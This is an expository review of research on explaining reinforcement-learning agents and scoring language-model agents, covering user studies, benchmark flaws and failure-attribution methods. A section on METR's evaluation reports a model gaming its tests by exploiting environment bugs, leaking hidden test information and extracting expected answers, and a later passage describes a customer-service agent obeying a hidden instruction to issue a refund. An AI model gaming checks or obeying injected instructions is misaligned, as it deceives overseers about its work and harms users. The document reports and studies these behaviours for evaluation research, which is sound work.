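These methods are much easier to use in a simulator. To estimate criticality, a program must either save and reload the simulator's state, which works best, or replay the episode from the start, which requires that the same actions always lead to the same states. Explaining returns with FastSVERL requires either new runs with features hidden or stored experience that covers what the agent would do without those features. The Deep State Identifier can select moments from recordings alone, so an engineer could use it on real drives, but confirming its choices would require changing the car's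 actions under the original road and traffic conditions, which no longer exist.

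## Experiments with people

To test whether explanations help people understand an agent, researchers give people the explanations and test what they can do with them. Rerunning a simulation can show that a return depended on the action at step 143, but not whether knowing this helps an engineer understand the agent. In most experiments with people, the explanations are about the agent's actions rather than its results, so the experiments provide only indirect evidence about explanations of how good a reward was or why the agent received it.

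### What the experiments measure

A common test is to show people a situation and ask what the agent will do next, as Madumal and colleagues did with StarCraft. The answers are easy to mark, but a score means little unless we know how often guessing would succeed. Someone who guesses between two directions gets two in a row right a quarter of the time. People can also predict correctly for the wrong reason. If a car slows down near schools, a person who believes it slows down on narrow roads will be right about a narrow school road but wrong about a wide one.

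Researchers can also ask people to compare agents, by choosing the better one or saying what each agent values most. Or they can ask people to describe how the agent works, then score the description against a list of facts. This can reveal misunderstandings in people who predict correctly, although the score depends on which facts the researchers list.

The easiest method is to ask people how much they trust the agent or how satisfied they are with the explanation, but these ratings can differ from test scores. The person with the mistaken theory about narrow roads may feel as satisfied as someone who knows about the school limit, because nothing has yet shown that the theory is wrong. An explanation that takes effort to read may teach people a lot without pleasing them. Trust is especially hard to interpret because, as Madumal and colleagues suggested, it also depends on how good the agent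 is.

If people share control with the agent, researchers can also observe whether those people leave it in control when it is likely to succeed and take over when it isn't.

### Splitting a prediction by type of reward

A Q-value is a single number, so it does not show which rewards the agent expects. *Reward decomposition* divides the reward into named types before training, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type:

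$$R(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} R_c(s,a) \qquad\qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} Q_c(s,a)$$

Here $C$ is the set of reward types. The agent chooses the action with the highest total. Suppose the car can turn onto the motorway or into the old town, and it has learned these values:

| Turn | New roads | Speeding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 2.3 | −0.5 | 1.8 |
| Old town | 1.7 | −0.1 | 1.6 |

The totals show only that the motorway scores slightly higher for the car. The separate values predict more new roads there but also a higher risk of a speeding penalty. A program can display these values as *reward bars* next to each action.

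The bars are a simpler version of Yau and colleagues' belief maps, with one number for each type of reward instead of one for each state and action. They also resemble outcome categories, and someone still has to choose the types, but the bars label rewards the agent expects rather than rewards it has received.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University. They excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects on each map. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points when it or its friends suffered damage. The reward was divided into six types, such as damage to an enemy fort and destruction of a friendly one.

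One group saw reward bars, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both and a control group saw neither. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of the agent's input that most affect its predictions. The program made these maps by changing a property of an object, for instance turning a friend into an enemy, and measuring how much the predicted rewards changed. In a two-hour session, participants predicted 14 of the agent's decisions, each before seeing the agent's choice and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions.

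People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than the control group did (p = 0.005). People who saw only one of the two did not do significantly better than the control group. When Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who had not, the difference was significant (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

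The reward bars also helped eight people find an error in the agent, and no one who hadn't seen the bars noticed it. The agent predicted large penalties for harming its friends, even in many cases where it was attacking an enemy. During training, it had sometimes picked targets at random and hit friends, and its predictions still included such accidents after the random choices had stopped.

The results for predicting actions were less favourable. No group improved during the session, and accuracy depended mostly on the situation. When the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. On three other decisions, the people who saw both explanations did worst and the control group did best. In one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. Someone in the control group gave exactly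 that reason, while people who saw both explanations tried to consider many more factors.

Seeing both explanations also added more time than the bars alone and the maps alone added in total. The group with both ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. The people who described the agent best were sometimes the worst at predicting it, so a study that measured only description or only prediction would have reached a different conclusion.

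### Choosing which moments to show

Reward bars explain one decision at a time, and nobody can look at thousands of them. A policy summary reduces the number by selecting a few moments that convey the agent's general strategy. HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Amir and Amir published in 2018, selects states by their importance:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Importance is the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions, which Grushin and colleagues also used as a quick substitute for criticality. On the road past the school, driving slowly has a Q-value of 2 and driving fast has a Q-value of −1, so the importance is 3. If the two values on an empty motorway are 2.1 and 2.0, the importance there is only 0.1. The summary would include the school road and leave out the motorway.

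Choosing moments only by importance can fill a summary with near-copies of one moment. Suppose a summary has room for two moments, and the candidates are the school road (importance 3.0), the same road one step later (2.9) and an icy bend (2.4). Plain HIGHLIGHTS would show the school road twice. A version called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV avoids states too similar to those already in the summary, so it would show the school road and the icy bend.

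A single terrible available action can also make an ordinary moment seem important. If the car could make an illegal U-turn on the motorway, with a Q-value of −1, the importance of that moment would rise from 0.1 to 3.1. Subtracting the second-best Q-value instead of the worst would keep it at 0.1. With either formula, HIGHLIGHTS depends on the agent's own predictions. If the car's Q-values near the school were wrongly 2 for both speeds, the summary would leave out the place where it keeps getting penalties.

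In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues tested the two methods together. They analysed answers from 127 people in an experiment with a simulated highway and from 159 in another with the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Participants saw moments from recordings of the agent, chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, with or without reward bars.

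The agents in each experiment had learned from different rewards. One highway agent, "Fast and Furious", earned 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for moving to the right-hand lane. For each pair of reward types, participants had to judge which one the agent preferred or whether it was indifferent.

Reward bars significantly improved the answers in both experiments. HIGHLIGHTS without bars was better than random moments in Ms. Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but not in the highway experiment. Combining HIGHLIGHTS with reward bars was no better overall than showing the bars for random moments, though it may have helped with agents whose preferences were close. For "Fast and Furious", people answered correctly 55% of the time with the combination and 44% with bars for random moments, but the margins of error overlap widely.

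Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the question suited reward bars particularly well. People had to say which type of reward the agent preferred, and the bars showed how much of each type it expected. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers had also determined the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, so the bars showed people some of the information used to set those answers. The groups also saw different formats, with still images for people who had bars and short videos for the others.

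Participants' ratings did not match how well they answered. In the highway experiment, confidence and satisfaction were about the same in every group, although the reward bars had helped people answer. In Ms. Pac-Man, the three groups with HIGHLIGHTS, reward bars or both gave mean ratings of 5.34 to 5.39, compared with 4.93 for the group with neither. People with reward bars did much better at answering than those who saw only HIGHLIGHTS videos, but rated their explanations about the same.

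### Naming the source of a reward

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, also separate rewards by source, but without changing the agent. They train an extra network, an *influence predictor*, for each source of reward $c$:

$$U_c(s_t,a_t) = |r^c_{t+1}| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

This is like the calculation in Q-learning, except that each predictor uses only the magnitude of one kind of reward. A high value means the reward has a strong influence nearby, whether good or bad.

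Suppose a user asks why the car took the ring road instead of driving past the school. The program simulates both routes and averages each predictor's values along each one. If the influence of speeding penalties averages 0.1 on the ring road and 0.6 on the school route, the program's explanation is that the school route passes through an area where penalties are a danger.

The predictors are separate from the agent, so they may not agree with it. In a simple grid world, their combined values gave the same action as the agent 72% of the time, and 83% of the time in states where at least one influence was above 0.1.

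In an online experiment with 81 people, the agent had to go up or down to reach a green square, and one type of coloured shape was dangerous, but participants did not know which type. After they made their first prediction, the program chose the dangerous shape so that everyone was wrong. Participants then saw an explanation and made predictions for two new layouts.

| Explanation | Both predictions correct | Clearly found the explanation useful |
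|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 86% | 81% |
| Average Q-value of each route | 67% | 48% |
| Heatmap of the agent's values | 63% | 32% |
| None | 55% | – |

Judging from the percentages, each group had only 19 to 21 people, and the top two rows differ by about four people. The experiential explanations had a significant advantage only over no explanation. According to the paper's abstract, however, they helped people predict better than other standard explanations did.

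This experiment comes fairly close to comparing explanations of how well an agent did with explanations of why. One group might learn that the average Q-value was 9.84 for going up and 9.66 for going down, meaning the agent rated going up higher. Another group learned that going down would take the agent past dangerous blue obstacles. But the Q-values were predictions for two possible routes, not comparisons with past results.

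The task also depended on knowing which shape was dangerous. Unlike the averages, the experiential explanation named that shape, so it is unsurprising that the averages helped less in a new layout. Alabdulkarim and colleagues did not test whether the sentence "blue squares are dangerous" would have worked as well without the comparison of routes.

People rated the experiential explanations highest on every question except trust. The mean rating for understanding how the agent moved was 4.38 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.28 for the average Q-values. In a more complicated game, Crafter, the researchers checked how closely the predictors matched the agent's values but reported no results from people.

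### Drawing the policy as a graph

CAPS (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries) shows an agent's whole policy as a graph. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues designed it for people who are not experts in reinforcement learning (*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, 2023).

The program records fewer than 500 steps of the agent's behaviour and groups similar states. To form the groups, it adds artificial points spread evenly over the possible states, then trains a decision tree to separate the recorded states from the artificial points. Regions full of recorded states become groups. Cutting the tree off at a higher level gives fewer, broader groups, and the program looks for a level that keeps the graph accurate and small.

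Each group becomes a node in a graph, and arrows show the agent's actions and the chances of moving to other nodes. A person supplies simple statements such as "car moves right", which the program combines into a description of each node. The graph also shows how many steps the agent needs to finish from each node and how likely it is to fail. One node for MountainCar, for example, shows 47 remaining steps and a 0% chance of failure. These numbers estimate how well the agent will do from a particular situation, but they don't compare that estimate with past results.

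Liu and colleagues tested CAPS and older graph methods by Topin and Veloso (2019) and by Zahavy and colleagues (2016) on 163 online workers. Each worker saw one image from MountainCar and picked the matching node. The researchers then revealed the correct node, and the worker predicted the next action.

| Graph | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3% | – |
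| Topin and Veloso | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 78% | 87% | 70% |

In their abstract, Liu and colleagues give 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best method, but the detailed results are 70% and 16%, which is still a large advantage. Without a graph, only one of 33 workers predicted correctly, probably because the car often has to drive away from its goal to build up speed.

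The test doesn't show which part of CAPS helped. The older graphs had no verbal descriptions, which must have made it harder to match a picture to a node. Of the 36 workers who found the right CAPS node, 32 also predicted the action. Testing a CAPS graph without descriptions would have shown whether its grouping of states was any better.

In a second study, students answered questions about two agents and could then ask what would happen if an agent did something else. Liu and colleagues recorded the students' confidence before and after. In a simple grid world, confidence rose for 15 of 51 students and fell for 10. In MountainCar, it rose for 21 of 44 and fell for 8. The abstract reports a rise for 68.2% of users, which doesn't match either result. The study had no comparison group, so students may have become more confident just by spending more time on the task.

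The students' initial confidence poorly predicted their understanding. Of the 31 students who started at the highest of four confidence levels in the grid world, only 55% correctly answered how many steps the agent would take. All nine who started at the second-lowest level answered correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest that confident students relied on what they thought they knew instead of using the graph.

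### Describing only the differences

A complete description of a policy can be long. A *contrastive explanation* shortens it by mentioning only the differences from a policy that the listener already knows:

$$e(S) = \begin{cases} \pi(S) & \text{if } \pi(S) \neq \pi_{\text{known}}(S) \\ \text{"same as the known policy"} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The explanation "the same as before, except that it avoids the school road" may be enough for someone who knows how the old version of the car drives, but they have to remember how it drove.

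Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested whether the saving is worth the effort. Participants first memorised how a player called Alice moved through a maze. She went up if her vertical position was below 10 and down otherwise, but stayed put if something blocked her way. Participants then used decision trees to predict another player's moves. A complete tree showed every move, while a contrastive tree showed some moves and marked the rest as the same as Alice's.

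Small trees had four or five end points, and large ones had nine or ten. When both trees were large, or only the contrastive tree was large, people answered significantly faster with the complete tree. Whenever the complete tree was small, people found it significantly easier to use. When the contrastive tree was small and the complete tree was large, neither had a significant advantage. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 92%, with no significant differences between the two types of tree.

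Contrastive explanations never did significantly better than complete ones, even at about half the size. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's rule in mind may have cancelled out the benefit, though 98% of participants could recall it correctly. They also note that their complete trees had to fit on a screen. For a policy that needs hundreds of branches, a short list of differences might still be better.

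The researchers generated the other player's rules at random instead of using a trained agent, so participants could not work out its moves from a sensible goal, as they might with a real agent. They also excluded 36 of the 87 recruits for failing the practice questions, so the results apply to people who could already read such trees fairly well.

How useful an explanation is also depends on the task. Narayanan and colleagues cite a study by Amitai and Amir (2022) in which people compared two trained agents. A summary of the agents' disagreements helped people pick the better agent more effectively than two complete summaries did. This task requires knowing how the agents differ, which a summary of disagreements shows directly.

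### Telling people how well a robot will do

These experiments mostly gave people explanations of what an agent would do and why. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) instead told participants how well a robot was likely to perform and observed when the participants let it drive.

The robot had to cross a simulated grid with craters and debris. It lost 1 point for each move, gained 100 for reaching the goal and lost 100 for falling into a crater. Before each task, a program simulated 100 attempts and compared the total rewards above 0 with those below 0. Suppose 80 attempts reach the goal with a total reward of 60 each, and 20 end in a crater with −110 each. The successes contribute 0.8 × 60 = 48, which outweighs the 0.2 × 110 = 22 from the failures.

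The program turned this balance into one of five levels of confidence, from "very bad" to "very good", and displayed a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". The formula printed in the paper probably contains a mistake, because with a threshold of 0 it can't produce the two lowest levels, which people saw in the experiment.

The 155 participants could drive the robot by hand or let it drive itself, and could switch at any time. They started each task with 5 bonus points and lost 0.1 for each move they made by hand, 3 for giving up and 5 for failing. This gave them a reason to trust the robot on easy maps and to take over on difficult ones. Everyone did some tasks without a report and others with one, which was based on the simulations for some people and random for the rest.

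The genuine reports significantly reduced failures compared with no report. But people also gave up more often when they saw a report, so part of the reduction may have come from abandoned tasks. Giving up could be sensible on a difficult map, since it carried a smaller penalty than failing. The statistical test treated 904 tasks as independent even though each person did several, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

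To measure reliance, Conlon and colleagues compared the number of moves made by the robot with the number made by the person:

$$\text{control proportion} = \frac{a_{\text{robot}} - a_{\text{person}}}{a_{\text{robot}} + a_{\text{person}}}$$

If the robot makes 30 moves and the person makes 10, the result is (30 − 10)/40 = 0.5. A result of −1 means the person made every move, and 1 means the robot did. People left the robot in control much more when its reported confidence was fair or better than when it was bad or very bad.

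They tended to do this even when the reports were random. A simple how-well statement can therefore change people's behaviour whether or not it is correct, so it helps only if the assessment behind it is accurate. A false "very good" could persuade someone to let a robot drive into a crater.

People's stated trust changed much less than their behaviour. Their ratings of the robot's reliability and capability were only slightly higher with genuine reports than with none, and neither difference was significant. Both ratings rose considerably when the robot drove well. Conlon and colleagues suggest that people rated how well the robot drove and did not consider how well it assessed itself. A questionnaire alone would have missed most of the effect of the reports.

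The reports predict the next result and use a fixed threshold, whereas a running-average label judges the last result against past ones. If a robot that has averaged 60 points then scores 40, the label would be "worse", although 40 is well above the threshold of 0. That label could help an engineer notice that the robot's performance has dropped, but someone deciding whether to drive the next map by hand needs to know how difficult that map is, which the average of past results does not show. Conlon and colleagues did not test a running-average message, so their results don't show whether people would understand one or use it well.

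### Small games and short sessions

The games in these experiments are much simpler than most tasks for which people would want explanations, usually with only a few actions and a clear goal for the agent. Anderson and colleagues built their own game to keep the number of choices small, and warn that their results may not hold for more complex strategy games. A simple game can hide both the benefits and the problems of an explanation. On four of the 14 decisions in their study, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly without any explanation.

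Most participants also had little time to learn. The experiment with experiential explanations took about ten minutes, and workers with a CAPS graph spent an average of 114 seconds on both questions. An engineer who works with the same agent for months might get used to reward bars and saliency maps that overwhelm a beginner. The engineer might also need details that these tests didn't cover, such as how often a certain penalty occurred last week.

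Studies with experts tend to be small. Zhang and colleagues, for example, tested causal graphs on eight players. Participants in the larger studies were mainly students and online workers, who had no responsibility for the agent and little to lose if they misunderstood it.

None of these experiments directly compared explanations of how well the agent did with explanations of why it received its rewards. A study could do this by showing four groups the same recorded drives. One group would see "better" and "worse" labels based on a running average, another would see outcome categories such as "speeding", a third would see both, and a control group would see only the rewards. Everyone would then judge whether the car had recently improved, identify the rules it had broken and predict its speed on a new school road. The "better" and "worse" labels should help most with judging improvement,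 and the categories with identifying broken rules. It is much less clear that either would help people predict the car's speed.

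## Scores and failure categories for language-model agents

A language-model agent works through a task in steps, for instance by searching the web or editing and running code. Developers train the underlying models partly by reinforcement learning. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) describes one common method, in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as rewards. Other methods score several answers to the same question and compare each score with the group's average.

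Developers and outside testers mostly judge the finished agent by how many tasks it completes, so people again ask how well it is doing and why it failed. Researchers who study these agents do not use Sovrano's terms "how-well" and "why" explanation, so applying them to this work is an interpretation.

### One model with three scores

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a person. It is not how long the agent can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). An agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes. METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6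 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of setup.

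The result depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of these figures robust. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, while the longest tasks take about a day.

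The rule for counting cheating changes the score. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at 20-hour tasks, solving three honestly, failing three and cheating on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if we discard the four attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. These rates would suggest a horizon below 20 hours, of 20 hours, and above 20 hours, respectively.

Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The best way to score such attempts depends on what we want to know. Someone who wants to delegate work to the agent should count cheating as failure, because the agent did not do the work as asked. But counting it as failure could underestimate what the model is capable of, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. To judge capability, METR used benchmark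 scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was probably not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

Even a plain performance score depends on outcome categories, and a running average would too. If a training program rewards successful cheating, an agent that learns to cheat will get "better than average" labels while it does less of the intended work.

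### When the test is wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 programming problems, each describing a fault in an open-source Python project. The agent changes the code, and a program then runs tests that the agent has not seen. The agent passes only if every test passes, and some runs counted as failures although the agent had done what the problem asked. METR faced a different scoring problem, which was how to count runs that broke the rules.

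*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the problems. OpenAI concludes that at least this share had tests that reject correct solutions.

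In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For one problem, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned. A correct fix with a different function name would fail with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

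The 59.4% is a share of only the problems that were difficult for o3. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. But these problems matter most when the best agents already solve nearly everything else. An engineer who tried to explain such a failure by looking for the agent's mistake might blame a harmless choice.

Passing the tests could be misleading too. OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, so the models had seen those problems in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model correctly recalled which version of the software had introduced a parameter that the tests required but the description did not.

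OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. According to the website NeuronFeed, OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and found serious flaws in about 30% of its 731 public tasks as well.

### Sorting failed runs

Even when a failure is genuine, the score does not explain it. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) therefore categorized the failures of systems in which several language-model agents work together. The categories are meant for the people who build these systems.

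Six experts began with 150 records of runs from five systems and no fixed list of categories. They labelled the problems they saw, compared cases and revised the labels until they found nothing new in further records, which took each expert more than 20 hours. They identified 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the work. For example, an agent may repeat steps, withhold information that another agent needs, or end a task too early.

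Three annotators then labelled five runs at a time, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. After three rounds, their agreement reached a *Cohen's kappa* of 0.88. This measure corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If two people each mark a rare failure in 10% of runs at random, they will agree in 82% of runs, mostly because neither marks it. If they actually agree in 94%, kappa is only (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.67.

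To label more runs, Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 model. Its accuracy was 94% and its kappa 0.77 when it was given examples from the human annotators, compared with 89% and 0.58 without them. Even with examples, about one in six of the failures it reported was wrong, and it missed 23% of those the experts had found. The labels may be accurate enough to estimate which failures are common, but they are not reliable for a single run.

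The experts' 0.88 also needs careful interpretation, because the annotators had just spent three rounds resolving their disagreements. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a similar study of research agents, reports that agreement on *AutoResearchEval*'s failure categories reached 0.85 only after five rounds. Agreement was lower in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), where two separate panels labelled 182 failed runs. The panels' kappa was 0.66, and a language model's agreement with their combined labels was 0.51.

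The model's labels also depended on the wording of its instructions. For the category "agent timeout", its kappa was 0.48 with the original description. When the researchers explicitly told the model to rank timeouts above other categories, it stopped using the label and kappa fell to 0. Broad categories tend to be easier to identify. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that models sometimes recognised general types of failure but struggled to decide which turn was responsible or whether a later reply had repaired a mistake.

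*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) used the same 14 failure types as Cemri and colleagues and compared a model's main label with a human check on 40 runs. The two matched in 87.5% of runs. But agreement shows only that the annotators apply the categories in the same way. They can agree that an agent failed to check its work even if checking would not have saved the run. Cemri and colleagues found that failures in checking were also common in successful runs, as *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out.

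Cemri and colleagues tested whether their categories could suggest improvements. In ChatDev, whose agents play roles in a software company, one agent sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive's consent. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%, and adding a check of the overall goal raised it by 15.6%. These results suggest that the categories can help developers find weaknesses in a system, but they do not show that the label on any particular run identified why it failed.

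### Correcting the blamed step

Testing the label on a particular run means changing the supposed mistake and rerunning the agent. Much of this work looks for the *decisive error*, the earliest step where a correct action would have turned failure into success. Taken literally, this definition would nearly always select the first step, because some different first step would have led to success in almost any solvable task. Annotators therefore also need to agree on what counts as a mistake.

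Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 cases from Who&When, a collection of failed runs in which people had marked the decisive error. They considered the label uncertain in 14. Nine of these runs contained several attempts with different plans, and each attempt could have its own decisive error. In seven, they found no clear mistake at the marked step. GPT-5 matched the human label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones, so some of its apparent errors may have been faults in the labels.

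Their own method uses a language model to suggest a mistake the agents made, edits the plan or instruction at that point, and reruns the agents three times. A diagnosis counts as validated if at least two runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents mostly follow the new instruction but make little progress. Across three sets of tasks, 15% to 35% of diagnoses were validated, 14% to 24% were refuted, and 29% to 67% were inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the correction.

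In one refuted case, the model's diagnosis was that a web-browsing agent had failed to find a file. The agent had already opened that file, and telling it to open the file again changed nothing. In an inconclusive case, the correction was to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for this. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and better handling of PDF files, the method solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

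*TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) obtained a much better result with human labels. Two annotators marked the decisive error in 102 failed coding runs, with a kappa of 0.78 before they discussed their differences. In 30 randomly chosen runs, the annotators corrected the marked step and let the agent continue, and all 30 runs then succeeded.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove the step was the only cause. A corrected plan can also make a run succeed despite an earlier mistake. The runs were also unusually clear, because Wang and colleagues started with 500 candidates, removed those with ambiguous descriptions or tests for unstated requirements, and kept only runs that failed exactly one test.

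Bonagiri and colleagues repaired 42.7% of failed runs by changing single steps, but they reran the agent's code only on programming problems. For the other tasks, a model predicted whether the change would have worked. They counted a step as responsible if at least one of three proposed corrections succeeded. On the programming problems, asking the model to criticise and revise its answer made larger changes but repaired 80% of failures, compared with 41% for their method, so a successful repair does not necessarily identify the cause of a failure.

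Who&When Pro avoids this uncertainty by using errors its developers inserted. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* describes how they replay a run exactly up to some step and insert one error there, which gave them 12,326 labelled runs. The cause is then known, though inserted errors may be easier to recognise than the mistakes agents make by themselves.

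### Restarting from every step

A test can also work without corrections. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) lets the agent choose again at a given step and measures how often the outcome changes. In his example, a customer-service agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, decides to obey, and then issues the refund. The agent made the decision one step before the refund, although the refund looks like the mistake. Shah checked the method only on artificial cases with known causes.

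Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested a similar idea on real coding runs. They restarted an agent many times from different points in a failed run and estimated its chance of success, $V(h_t)$, after each step. The loss at step $t$ is

$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$$

If the agent's chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.1 when it adopts a wrong theory about a fault, that step has a loss of 0.5. In an environment without randomness, the loss is the negative of the advantage. Comparing the agent's result with an average therefore helps explain why it did well or badly, as well as how well it did, because the comparison helps locate the step that mattered.

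Shen and colleagues used 15,576 restarts to estimate how the chance of success changed during 47 failed runs of one agent. They also asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each run. For 66% of the 162 labels, the estimated chance of success did not fall at the marked step, and only seven of 188 answers named the step where it fell most. Two of the models also reported mistakes in eight of ten successful runs. A human annotator flagged only one of those ten, but when the researchers tested ten human labels on failed runs, the estimated chance of success did not fall at five of them.

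As a practical test, Shen and colleagues considered a program that abandons a failing run and starts again with the steps that remain. Using the measured chances of success to decide when to restart raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the point a model labeled lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08. They did not test whether these explanations helped people understand the agent.

I would not conclude that two thirds of the labels were wrong. Many of the estimates used only 16 restarts on each side of the step. If the true chance of success fell from 0.5 to 0.4, such a test would show no fall about a third of the time. Most labels also came from runs whose chance of success fell gradually, with no single decisive step.

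More importantly, this measure, like criticality, can miss a mistake that the agent always makes. If the agent always misreads a certain file at step 12, its chance of success is already close to 0 at step 11, so it can barely fall at step 12. A judge who marks step 12 has still found a real mistake, and correcting it might save the run.

The runs also came from SWE-bench Verified. Shen and colleagues used only tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, which excludes tasks whose tests reject everything it writes. But a task whose tests require a particular function name could remain if the agent sometimes happens to choose that name. The chance of success would then fall sharply at the step where the agent chose another name, even though its code was correct.
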